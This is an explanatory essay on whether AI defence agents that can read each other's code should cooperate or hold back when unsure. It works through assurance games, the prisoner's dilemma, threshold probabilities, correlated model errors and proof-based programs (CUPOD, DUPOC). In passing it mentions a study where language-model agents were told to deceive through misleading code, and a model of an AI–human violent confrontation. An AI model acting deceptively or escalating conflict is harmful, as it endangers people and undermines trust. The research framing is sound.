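# Lenient cooperation defaults as a safeguard against accidental conflict between AI systems

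## Two AI systems that can inspect each other, and the case for leniency

An agent with a lenient default cooperates, or at least holds back, when it cannot reliably predict another agent. An agent with a strict default defects or strikes unless it has good evidence that the other will cooperate. The choice matters most when powerful systems face each other in a crisis, because a wrong forecast of attack can start a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities among the abilities that cooperation depends on, and an agent falls back on its default when it lacks that understanding.

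### A standoff between two defence agents

Take two automated defence agents, A and B, whose owners are rival states. Each can disable the other's military network, and each can read the other's code. In a crisis each has to choose whether to hold or to strike, without seeing the other's choice. Give the outcomes these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −60 |
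| **A strikes** | A: −60, B: −100 | A: −60, B: −60 |

An agent that strikes gets −60 whatever the other does, because a strike always starts a war. An agent that holds while its rival strikes gets −100, because it loses its network and has to fight the war without it.

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold if the other holds and to strike only if the other will strike. If A knew that B would hold, A would hold too, since 0 is better than −60. If A knew that B would strike, A would do better to strike, since −60 is better than −100. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone), one where both hold and one where both strike. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the same structure through Rousseau's stag hunt, which gives the game its other name. Hunters who all stay at their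 posts catch a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, and one who leaves does so because he doubts the others will stay.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines a conflict as costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer. Any war between A and B is also costly in this sense, because both prefer mutual holding.

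The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape. Each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

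Changing one payoff turns the standoff into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a surprise strike on a rival that holds would win the war with few losses and bring the attacker +20 instead of −60. Then T = 20, R = 0, P = −60 and S = −100, and A would strike even if it knew that B was going to hold. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among learning agents, attributes defection in the stag hunt to fear and defection in the prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed.

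It is not obvious which game a real standoff would resemble. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on game theory, treats a negotiation over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that secretly accelerates while its rival accepts limits gains regional dominance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a standoff between human authorities and a very capable AI as an assurance game, with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. But in that model, once the AI expects to do at least as well by fighting as by staying peaceful, the humans' best policy is to strike first. Leniency is much easier to defend when the rival gains nothing by attacking an agent that refrains from striking. The example therefore favors leniency by assuming that a strike always means war, and it supports leniency less strongly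 if a first strike could win outright.

### Program games

The analysis so far would apply equally to two generals, but A and B can also read each other's source code. Game theorists study this ability through the program game, in which each owner submits a program that reads the other owner's program before choosing an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. Write run(a‖b) for the action that program a outputs after reading program b. If the two owners submit a and b, the programs play run(a‖b) and run(b‖a), and each owner receives the underlying game's payoff for that pair of actions. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner could do better by submitting a different one while the other's stayed the same.

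If programs can read each other's code, mutual cooperation can be stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. The oldest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it through four separate works, from 1984 to 2004. If both owners submit it, both get R, which is 3 in the traditional values. An owner who switches to anything else meets defection and gets at most 1. This design is fragile because the match has to be exact. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make the program defect. Later designs look at what the other program does instead of how it is written, either by simulating it or by searching for proofs about it.

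Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that they are quite a literal model of how different parties could deploy AI systems. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which Oesterheld wrote with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer, likewise offers them as a model of the people who design AI agents. However, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this kind of mutual transparency has not yet found practical applications.

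Rival militaries also have an obvious reason to refuse inspection, since code that shows good intentions may also show vulnerabilities. Clifton suggests a partial fix in which the agents make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. Oesterheld points out to Filan that trading firms keep their bots secret because one firm's gain is roughly another's loss. The owners of A and B, by contrast, each gain if the other can see that its agent will hold.

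### Why inspection leaves doubt

Suppose the owners do agree to inspection. A can still fail to learn what B will do, for four reasons.

B's code may be too complicated to analyse in the time available. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden. Models did worse on programs that involve chance. Current models would probably score higher, but these programs were short Python scripts and the partner was fixed, so no model had to work out how a program would respond to the model's own code. A real defence agent would presumably be a large neural network rather than a short script. Clifton raises the possibility that the only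 way to learn how willing very complex agents are to fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of them.

Predicting B's behavior is also circular, because B's choice depends on what B concludes about A. If A simulates B, the simulated B starts simulating A, which starts simulating B, and the process never finishes. Researchers have found ways out of this loop for some kinds of program, but A cannot assume that B is such a program.

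The code that A inspects may also differ from the code that runs. B's owner could hand over a peaceful version and deploy another, or keep extra copies elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would not reveal non-public deployments, such as those for cyber-attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring every copy of a model is difficult because inspectors would have to know everywhere it runs. It suggests securing a data centre so tightly that the model cannot leave, and then monitoring the data centre. A rival's defence ministry seems to be among the owners least likely to accept that.

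Finally, an owner can write code so that others misread it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their agents to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code, and only those agents wrote programs with feints. They did not do much better than their opponents. This is mildly reassuring, though the stakes were only points in a game.

In their extended model, Duclaux and colleagues represent the uncertainty left by an imperfect inspection as a belief that a program receives about the other program. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other owner might have submitted. With full transparency, all the probability falls on the program actually submitted, while with no transparency the belief is the same whatever the other owner submits, which returns the players to the ordinary game. For the purpose of setting a default, A is in doubt when its belief gives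 substantial probability both to programs that would hold and to programs that would strike.

### The argument for leniency

The case for a lenient default starts from that state of doubt:

1. War costs each agent far more than restraint usually does.
2. Predictions of the other agent sometimes fail, even with inspection.
3. An error on one side provokes the other, so a false alarm can bring about the attack that it forecast.
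4. Therefore an agent in doubt should cooperate, or at least hold.

The word "usually" matters because the case for restraint depends on the payoffs. If B holds, A loses nothing by showing restraint. If B strikes, restraint leaves A with −100 instead of −60, a loss of 40. A needless war loses A 60. Those two losses determine how likely an attack must be before striking is the better bet. Jervis's account centers on how much a state stands to lose if it is caught out. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy need not react "at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace", whereas a hunter who will starve without food today may go for the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. If a successful strike on A meant −1,000 instead of −100, the first premise would be much harder to defend.

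An agent can provoke a conflict without attacking. In Jervis's account, a hunter who voices a suspicion makes the others fear that he will leave, which gives them a reason to leave first. When agents can read each other's code, the suspicion doesn't have to be voiced. If B finds a strict default in A's code and can tell that A is unsure about B, B has good grounds to expect a strike, and its best choice becomes pre-emption (striking first because one believes the other is about to strike). This can happen even if neither agent has a hostile aim.

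When both agents are in doubt, two strict defaults lead to war, at −60 each, and two lenient defaults lead to peace, at 0 each. If one is strict and the other lenient, the lenient agent gets −100 and the strict one −60. These are the payoffs of the original standoff, so choosing a default is itself an assurance game between the owners. Leniency is better than strictness against a lenient rival but worse against a strict one. A cannot tell from the numbered argument alone which rival it is facing, and a hostile owner would supply code that looks peaceful.

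Another gap is that the default only operates when A recognises that its prediction is unreliable. An agent that is wrong but confident will strike under either rule. Hammond and colleagues think that suitably robust AI systems could give calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty and so avoid some of the misjudgements that worsen human conflicts. They also warn that systems that are not robust could cause rapid unintended escalation in military command. A lenient default would help well-calibrated systems much more than badly calibrated ones.

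Two objections apply to the whole policy. A hostile rival can make itself hard to read and then attack an agent that holds back whenever it is unsure. Leniency may also weaken deterrence, because an attacker who expects hesitation has less reason to fear retaliation.

### Leniency, forgiveness and delay

An agent with a lenient default reads the other agent's code and cooperates unless it reliably predicts an attack, in which case it strikes. Several similar policies are easy to confuse with this one. The simplest is unconditional cooperation, where the agent ignores the other's code and cooperates with everyone, including a program that always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write a lenient rule as a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, giving the opponent "the benefit of the doubt".

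Forgiveness concerns what happens after a defection. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reversed their moves. Their paper, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, calls a strategy lenient if it does not retaliate for a first defection, and forgiving if it tries to return to cooperation after punishing. A player can have either trait without the other. Leniency in this sense is a response to a defection, while A's default applies before B has done anything. If the first strike disables A's network, there may be no later round in which to forgive.

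Delay is the hardest to separate from leniency, since an agent that waits for more information is also holding while it waits. The difference shows when time runs out. If an agent studied B's code for ten minutes without reaching a conclusion, it would strike under a strict default and hold under a lenient one. Critch and colleagues observe that an agent which thinks for a while and concludes nothing still takes some action, even if the action is only further delay. Each extra minute A spends on analysis exposes it to a surprise attack as much as deciding to hold for that minute would.

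### Where evidence could come from

A and B are hypothetical, so the evidence has to come from related cases. Expected-loss calculations can show how sure an agent should be that it faces an attack before it strikes, given the payoffs. Theorems about programs that read each other's code can show whether leniency leads to cooperation when the reasoning is exact, but neural networks under time pressure reason much less exactly. Tournaments and laboratory experiments with repeated games include errors and show how lenient strategies perform against a mix of opponents, but their players get another round, which A and B may not.

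Leniency does little to prevent wars that start for reasons other than misprediction, so research on the causes of war helps show how much of the problem a lenient default could fix. The history of nuclear false alarms shows what people did when a warning system reported an attack that was not coming. Those cases all favour restraint in hindsight, so they should be considered alongside air-defence incidents, in which crews have erred both by firing too soon and by holding fire too long. Wargames can test how people and language models behave in a crisis, but the crisis is invented and mistakes have no real consequences. Work on exploitation and deterrence covers a case that the numbered argument leaves out, in which a rival reads the lenient default in A's code and plans around it.

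## Weighing a false alarm against a missed attack

The case for leniency assumes that war harms each agent far more than restraint usually does. Decision theory can express this assumption as a threshold probability of attack, above which agent A should strike.

### The threshold

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015, *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*). Let p be the probability that B will strike. In the standoff, the expected value of striking is −60 and that of holding is −100p, so striking is better only when p is above 0.6.

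The comparison works for other payoffs too. Let a be A's loss from striking an agent that would have held, and let b be A's extra loss from holding when the other agent strikes. A strike costs A the amount a with probability 1 − p and saves it b with probability p. A should strike only if pb > (1 − p)a, which rearranges to:

p > a / (a + b)

In the standoff, a is 60 and b is 40, which again gives 0.6. An agent with no idea what B will do, and which therefore treats the two possibilities as equally likely, should hold.

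Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out this threshold for American and Soviet nuclear forces and called it the "critical risk". For Soviet leaders, it was the probability of an American strike at which they would be indifferent between striking and waiting.

It is tempting to argue that powerful AI systems should hold when in doubt simply because so much is at stake. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b:

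| Case | a | b | Strike if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original standoff | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Every payoff 1,000 times larger | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.6 |
| Striking a holder costs A little | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| B's first strike would cost A 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 0.06 |

If a needless strike would lead only to a brief skirmish, A should strike once the chance of attack reaches 25%. If B's first strike would be ruinous, a 7% chance is enough. High stakes favor leniency only when most of the potential harm would come from a needless war.

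Each side can also change the other's threshold. Ellsberg's example is a proposal to put American missiles in Europe that were easy to hit and slow to launch. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have done a lot of damage in an American first strike, so waiting would have become more dangerous for Soviet leaders and their critical risk would have fallen. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect because they survive a first strike and add little to the other side's fear of being struck first.

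### Base rates

A cannot observe p directly, so it has to estimate p from how often such crises lead to attacks and from its sensor readings. Suppose B attacks in 1 of every 1,000 crises like this one, and A's sensor raises an alarm in 95% of attacks and in 2% of crises where no attack is coming.

In a million such crises there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 950 of them and raise 19,980 false alarms in the other 999,000 crises. After one alarm the probability of attack is therefore 950 out of 20,930, or about 4.5%, and A should hold. If A had a second, equally good sensor whose errors were independent of the first one's, both would sound in about 900 of the crises with an attack and about 400 of the crises without one. After two alarms the probability of attack is about 69%, which is above 0.6, so A should strike.

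Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for picking out signals from noise, gives the same answer in a more general form. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, take their formula from work on electronic signals in 1954. It gives the best decision threshold, S, as the ratio of two prior probabilities multiplied by a ratio of benefits and costs. For A, this is:

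S = (probability of no attack / probability of attack) × (a / b)

S is how many times likelier the evidence has to be under attack than under no attack before A should act on it. Here it is 999 × 1.5, or about 1,500. One alarm is only 47.5 times likelier under attack (95% against 2%), while two independent alarms are about 2,256 times likelier. (Swets and colleagues call a threshold "lenient" when it takes little evidence to declare that the condition is present. For A, that would be a strict default.)

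A sensor can be quite accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe a detector for explosives in luggage that would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags. In normal use, it would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for each bomb. They make a similar point about cracks in aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that inspectors who acted on slight evidence would ground an unworkable number of sound planes, even though lives matter more than the cost of grounding a plane.

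Base rates favour leniency only while attacks are rare, however. Manufacturers chose thresholds for HIV tests when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and the thresholds stayed the same when clinics began testing people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000, and across that range the best value of S would have fallen from about 3,000 to nearly 1. A defence agent could make the same mistake by using a peacetime base rate in a crisis. With A's sensor, one alarm justifies a strike once the prior probability of attack is above about 3%, and in a serious standoff the probability might well be higher than that.

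A silent sensor is also evidence. If only one of A's two independent sensors sounds, the probability of attack drops from 4.5% to about 0.24%. Silence can also raise the probability of attack, because a fleet preparing a surprise attack has more reason than usual to keep quiet. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time.

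### When alarms share a fault

The 69% figure assumes that the two sensors err independently. Sensors that run the same faulty software or receive the same forged data tend to raise false alarms together, so the second alarm gives A much less evidence of an attack.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two detectors make the same error. If each has a false-alarm rate f, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both raise a false alarm is:

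f² + ρf(1 − f)

With f at 2% and no correlation, the chance that both sensors give a false alarm together is 0.04%. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.63%, nearly sixteen times as high. If the sensors still catch real attacks together as often as before, the probability of attack after two alarms falls from 69% to about 13%, and A should hold. A correlation of little more than 0.01 would bring that probability below 60%, and an owner would need at least tens of thousands of test runs to rule out a correlation that small.

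A's sensors might well be AI models that read intelligence reports or B's code, and evidence suggests that such models' errors are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. When they read the models' judgements from internal activations, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. If A used two models from different families instead of the same one, the probability of an attack after two alarms would rise from about 11% to 14%, which is still far too low to justify a strike.

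Adding more models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. A's owner can't count on better models to solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It also reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

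*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about real events. This number shouldn't go into the formula above, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would show some correlation even if their forecasts were unrelated. The models in these studies were also not looking for attacks, and the errors of two military sensors that work on different physical principles might be much less correlated. Still, an owner should not assume that two alarms are independent just because they come from different suppliers.

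### Why the argument fails in a prisoner's dilemma

So far a has been positive, because A loses something by striking a rival that would have held. In the version of the standoff where a surprise strike wins outright, A instead gains 20 by striking if B holds, so a is −20. A gains 40 by striking if B strikes. Striking is therefore better at every value of p, so there is no threshold, and doubt about B gives A no reason to hold.

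A simpler prisoner's dilemma has payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1 (S here is the sucker's payoff). A player gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a better forecast makes no difference.

This reasoning treats B's action as fixed. If B reads A's program before acting, A's choice can affect B's. Suppose B reads A's choice correctly with probability q and copies whatever it reads. The expected payoffs to A are:

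- for cooperating, 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1
- for defecting, 0 × q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 3q

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3q − 1 ≥ 3 − 3q, which means q ≥ 2/3. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is q ≥ (T − S) / (T − S + R − P). The threshold is also 2/3 in the version of the standoff where a first strike wins.

Cooperation here depends on how well B can read A. A may have to choose while knowing very little about how likely B is to misread it, but that uncertainty is not the reason to cooperate. In the assurance game, by contrast, A can have good reason to hold even when B cannot read it at all, if p is low enough.

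An accuracy of two thirds seems modest, and the best model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested exceeded it on short scripts. The assumption that B copies what it reads is stronger. If B might instead always defect, then at q = 0.9, A should cooperate only if the probability that B is a copier is at least about 42%.

When B cannot read A, it falls back on its own default. Suppose B learns nothing about A in a share u of cases and reads it perfectly in the rest, and A cannot tell in advance which cases are which. With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, A does best to cooperate as long as u is no more than 2/3, whether B's default is lenient or strict. In the standoff with the winning first strike, A should hold for u up to 0.75 if B is lenient, but only up to 0.6 if B is strict. Leniency gives A the better incentive there because A loses more by holding against a strike (40) than it gains from a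 surprise attack (20). With the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, strictness gives the better incentive because A gains more by defecting against a cooperator than it loses by cooperating with a defector. This analysis takes u as given, but a hostile owner would try to raise it.

### Guessed probabilities and worst cases

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. The "1 in 1,000" figure is invented, because there is no record of standoffs between AI defence agents to estimate a base rate from. Nuclear warning has had the same problem. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that probabilities for attacks and signals may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for them.

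One reply is to check whether the answer changes over a range of guesses. With A's sensors, the probability of attack comes out as follows:

| Chance of attack before any alarm | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms, error correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 69% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | over 99% | 94% |

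With a threshold of 0.6, A should hold after a single alarm in the first three rows, so the owner does not need a precise estimate there. Two alarms are harder to judge because the answer depends on both the base rate and the correlation. In the fourth row, A should strike after one alarm. If the owner cannot tell whether the standoff is more like the second row or the fourth, the calculation does not determine what A should do.

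The base rate also depends on A's policy, because B's decision is based partly on what it expects A to do. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial probability of attack.

A's code will strike on some evidence and not on other evidence, so it has a threshold even if nobody estimates the probabilities. In that case, nobody has chosen the threshold deliberately. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study in which 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Some raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked specimen. If a rule is written down with rough numbers, people can at least criticize it before a crisis.

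The payoffs are guesses too. Ellsberg's payoffs represent preferences between gambles as well as a ranking of outcomes. On that reading, giving a strike −60 means A's owner would be indifferent between a certain war and a gamble with a 60% chance of −100 and a 40% chance of peace. The threshold of 0.6 is therefore already part of the owner's preferences. An owner can use the formula to see what those preferences imply, but not to check whether they are sensible.

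Others would set the probabilities aside and plan for the worst case, which does not reliably favor either default. Under the maximin rule, an agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A's worst outcome is −60 if it strikes and −100 if it holds, so it should strike, even if the chance of attack is one in a billion. Under the minimax regret rule, an agent picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an outcome is than the best it could have achieved in hindsight. A's maximum regret is 40 if it holds and 60 if it strikes, so it should hold, even if an attack is almost certain. Neither answer is believable at these extremes, because the alarms have no effect on the choice under either rule.

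People may fall into worst-case thinking unintentionally. In prospect theory, a psychological account of choice that Lynn and colleagues summarise, people give very low probabilities too much weight. An owner who sets A's threshold by instinct could overreact to a small chance of attack or, just as easily, to a small chance that a strike escalates.

Worst-case reasoning looks most persuasive when the only options are to strike or do nothing. Blum and Paté-Cornell model a less drastic choice, where an analyst repeatedly chooses between issuing an alert and waiting for another signal. An alert carries a fixed penalty whether or not it is true, and failing to warn in time carries a larger one. Waiting is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond.

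A could have a similar option. Suppose it can isolate part of its network at a loss of 1, which would save it 30 if B struck. This is worth doing when the probability of attack is above 1/30, or about 3.3%, so a single alarm, which puts the probability at 4.5%, is enough to justify it. Isolating the network also makes it safer for A to keep holding, as long as B does not mistake the precaution for preparation to attack. The extra loss b falls from 40 to 10, which raises the threshold for a strike from 60% to about 86%. Two independent alarms, which put the probability at 69%, would then no longer justify a strike.

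## What theorems and simulations show about programs that read each other

So far, A has estimated the probability of what B will do from sensor alarms and base rates. If A can read B's code, it can also try to work out exactly what B will do, by proving theorems about the code or by running it. Some results about programs that do this to each other count against the simplest kind of lenient default, while others support a more limited leniency.

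### A lenient program and a strict one

Critch and colleagues analyse two programs with opposite defaults. CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is lenient. It checks every string up to k characters long, a limit set by its owner, for a valid proof that the other program will defect against CUPOD. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is strict. It searches the same strings for a proof that the other program will cooperate with DUPOC, and it defects unless it finds one. In the standoff, cooperating means holding and defecting means striking.

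CUPOD's choice can depend on the size of its budget. Proving that an unconditional defector will defect is easy but takes more than ten characters, so CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters finds no proof and cooperates with the defector. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Each program has a guarantee that holds at every budget. CUPOD never exploits another program, meaning it never defects against one that cooperates. It defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect, and the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, so the other program does defect. No program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and by soundness the other program does.

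Suppose two CUPODs with the same large budget meet. One defects only if it finds a proof that the other defects, the other defects only if it finds a proof that the first defects, and so on. It seems that no finite proof could contain this endless chain, so both searches should fail and both programs should cooperate. By the same reasoning, two DUPOCs should defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and after five minutes of discussion, around 95% said they would defect.

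The answer is wrong. When the budget is large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate.

### How a forecast of defection can prove itself

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement p is true whenever p has a proof, then the system can prove p itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the theorem to proofs of limited length, which real programs need because they cannot search forever.

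For two CUPODs, let p be the statement "both programs defect". This statement is self-fulfilling. If it has a proof within the budget, both programs find the proof and defect because of it. Anyone can verify this from the code without knowing whether such a proof exists. The rest of the argument constructs one:

1. Write a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a short proof, then both programs defect." Here "short" means well within the budget. Logicians have a standard method for writing such sentences.
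2. Suppose that Ψ has a short proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical process, so the system can also prove, without using many more characters, that Ψ has a short proof. Combining that fact with Ψ gives a proof that both programs defect, and this proof still fits within the budget.
3. Both programs would find that proof and defect. So if Ψ has a short proof, both programs defect.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is Ψ itself, so the first three steps amount to a proof of Ψ. For a particular k, this proof needs a fixed number of characters plus enough digits to write k, so it counts as short once k is large.
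5. Since Ψ is true and has a short proof, both programs defect. As in step 2, a proof of this fits within the budget, and both programs find it.

If "defect" becomes "cooperate" throughout, the same steps show that two DUPOCs cooperate.

In both cases the programs do the opposite of their default. A program takes its default action only when its search fails, so proving that it will take that action requires proving that the search fails. It takes the other action, which for a lenient program is defection, as soon as it finds a proof, so predicting that action can bring it about.

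*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* shows that two differently written programs with unequal budgets will also cooperate with each other if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that both budgets are large enough and allow for the length of the other's code. Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version of DUPOC. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q itself. With q at 95% and a large budget, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

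### When the lenient program meets the strict one

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD when both had large budgets, but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for budgets of any size, as long as the two are equal, and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

Their argument relies on a symmetry. CUPOD is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout its code. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system in which the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the words in both programs therefore reverses what both of them do. When DUPOC plays CUPOD, the swap turns each program into the other and leaves the pair unchanged, so the two must take opposite actions. No program can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

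CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC will defect, and DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate. Neither finds one, however high their shared limit on proof length. Both statements are true, but each is true only because the other program's search fails, and proving that a search fails can take more characters than the limit allows. Each program therefore follows its default, so CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects.

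Neither program's code mentions payoffs, so these results also apply to the original standoff. The table gives A's payoff first:

| A's program and B's program | Budget too small to find any proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD and CUPOD | 0, 0 | −60, −60 |
| DUPOC and DUPOC | −60, −60 | 0, 0 |
| CUPOD and DUPOC | −100, −60 | −100, −60 |

With a small budget, choosing a default is the same assurance game as before, and two lenient agents stay at peace. With a large budget, an owner choosing between these two programs never does worse with DUPOC, whichever one the rival picks.

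Two lenient agents of this kind therefore cooperate only while neither can analyse the other well. If both got better at analysis, they could come into conflict without either becoming more hostile. Nobody has calculated how large a budget this would take, because the theorems show only that a threshold exists. Checking every string in order would be impractically slow, but Critch and colleagues point out that a program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. AI systems are now good at finding proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean that Duclaux and colleagues produced in about two months.

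Proving things about a real defence agent would be much harder. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. For now, the small-budget column seems closer to the situation of A and B, and a lenient default does better in that column if the rival is lenient too.

Critch and colleagues argue that transparency can end cooperation between human institutions, which can open their rules and records to inspection much as an owner can reveal code. Two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other, while each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict the other's defection. If they then become transparent, both may defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies before revealing their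 inner workings. They also sketch a "cooperative affidavit", a statement that both institutions will cooperate, which both sign after inspecting each other. The statement is circular, but it can be self-fulfilling if each institution has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

This advice is good only if the inspection works. If both owners in the standoff switched to DUPOC but could prove nothing about each other's agents, the result would be war, with a payoff of −60 for each owner.

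### Changing what the lenient agent tests

One might try to repair CUPOD by having it defect only if cooperating would lead the other program to defect. Critch and colleagues define such a program, DIMCID, and state that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong and that with a large budget, DIMCID defects against every program. DIMCID searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects" and defects if it finds one. Defecting makes the "if" part false, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true whoever the opponent is, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

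A better repair is to test how B treats some other agent. Duclaux and colleagues include a program, TitForTatBot, that simulates its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies whatever the opponent does there. This avoids the circularity because an unconditional cooperator does not analyse anything. TitForTatBot cooperates with copies of itself, CUPOD and DUPOC, and defects against an unconditional defector. But a hostile owner could beat it with code that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against everyone else.

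### Acting on a belief instead of a proof

A would usually have some evidence about B but no proof. In the extended model of Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives only a belief about its opponent. It adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold, which they call caution. A program with caution 0.5 needs a total of at least 50%, while one with caution 1 needs 100%.

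The tests used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, CUPOD, DUPOC, TitForTatBot and three others that simulate their opponent against simple test programs. In each test, all eight had the same caution level. There were two kinds of signal about the opponent. The behavioural signal made programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and the syntactic signal did the same for programs with similar code.

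Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). With eight equally likely programs, identifying the opponent takes three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 is worth about one and a half questions. For each caution level, Duclaux and colleagues looked for the lowest transparency at which the owners could sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium:

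| Caution | Lowest transparency, behavioural signal | Lowest transparency, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

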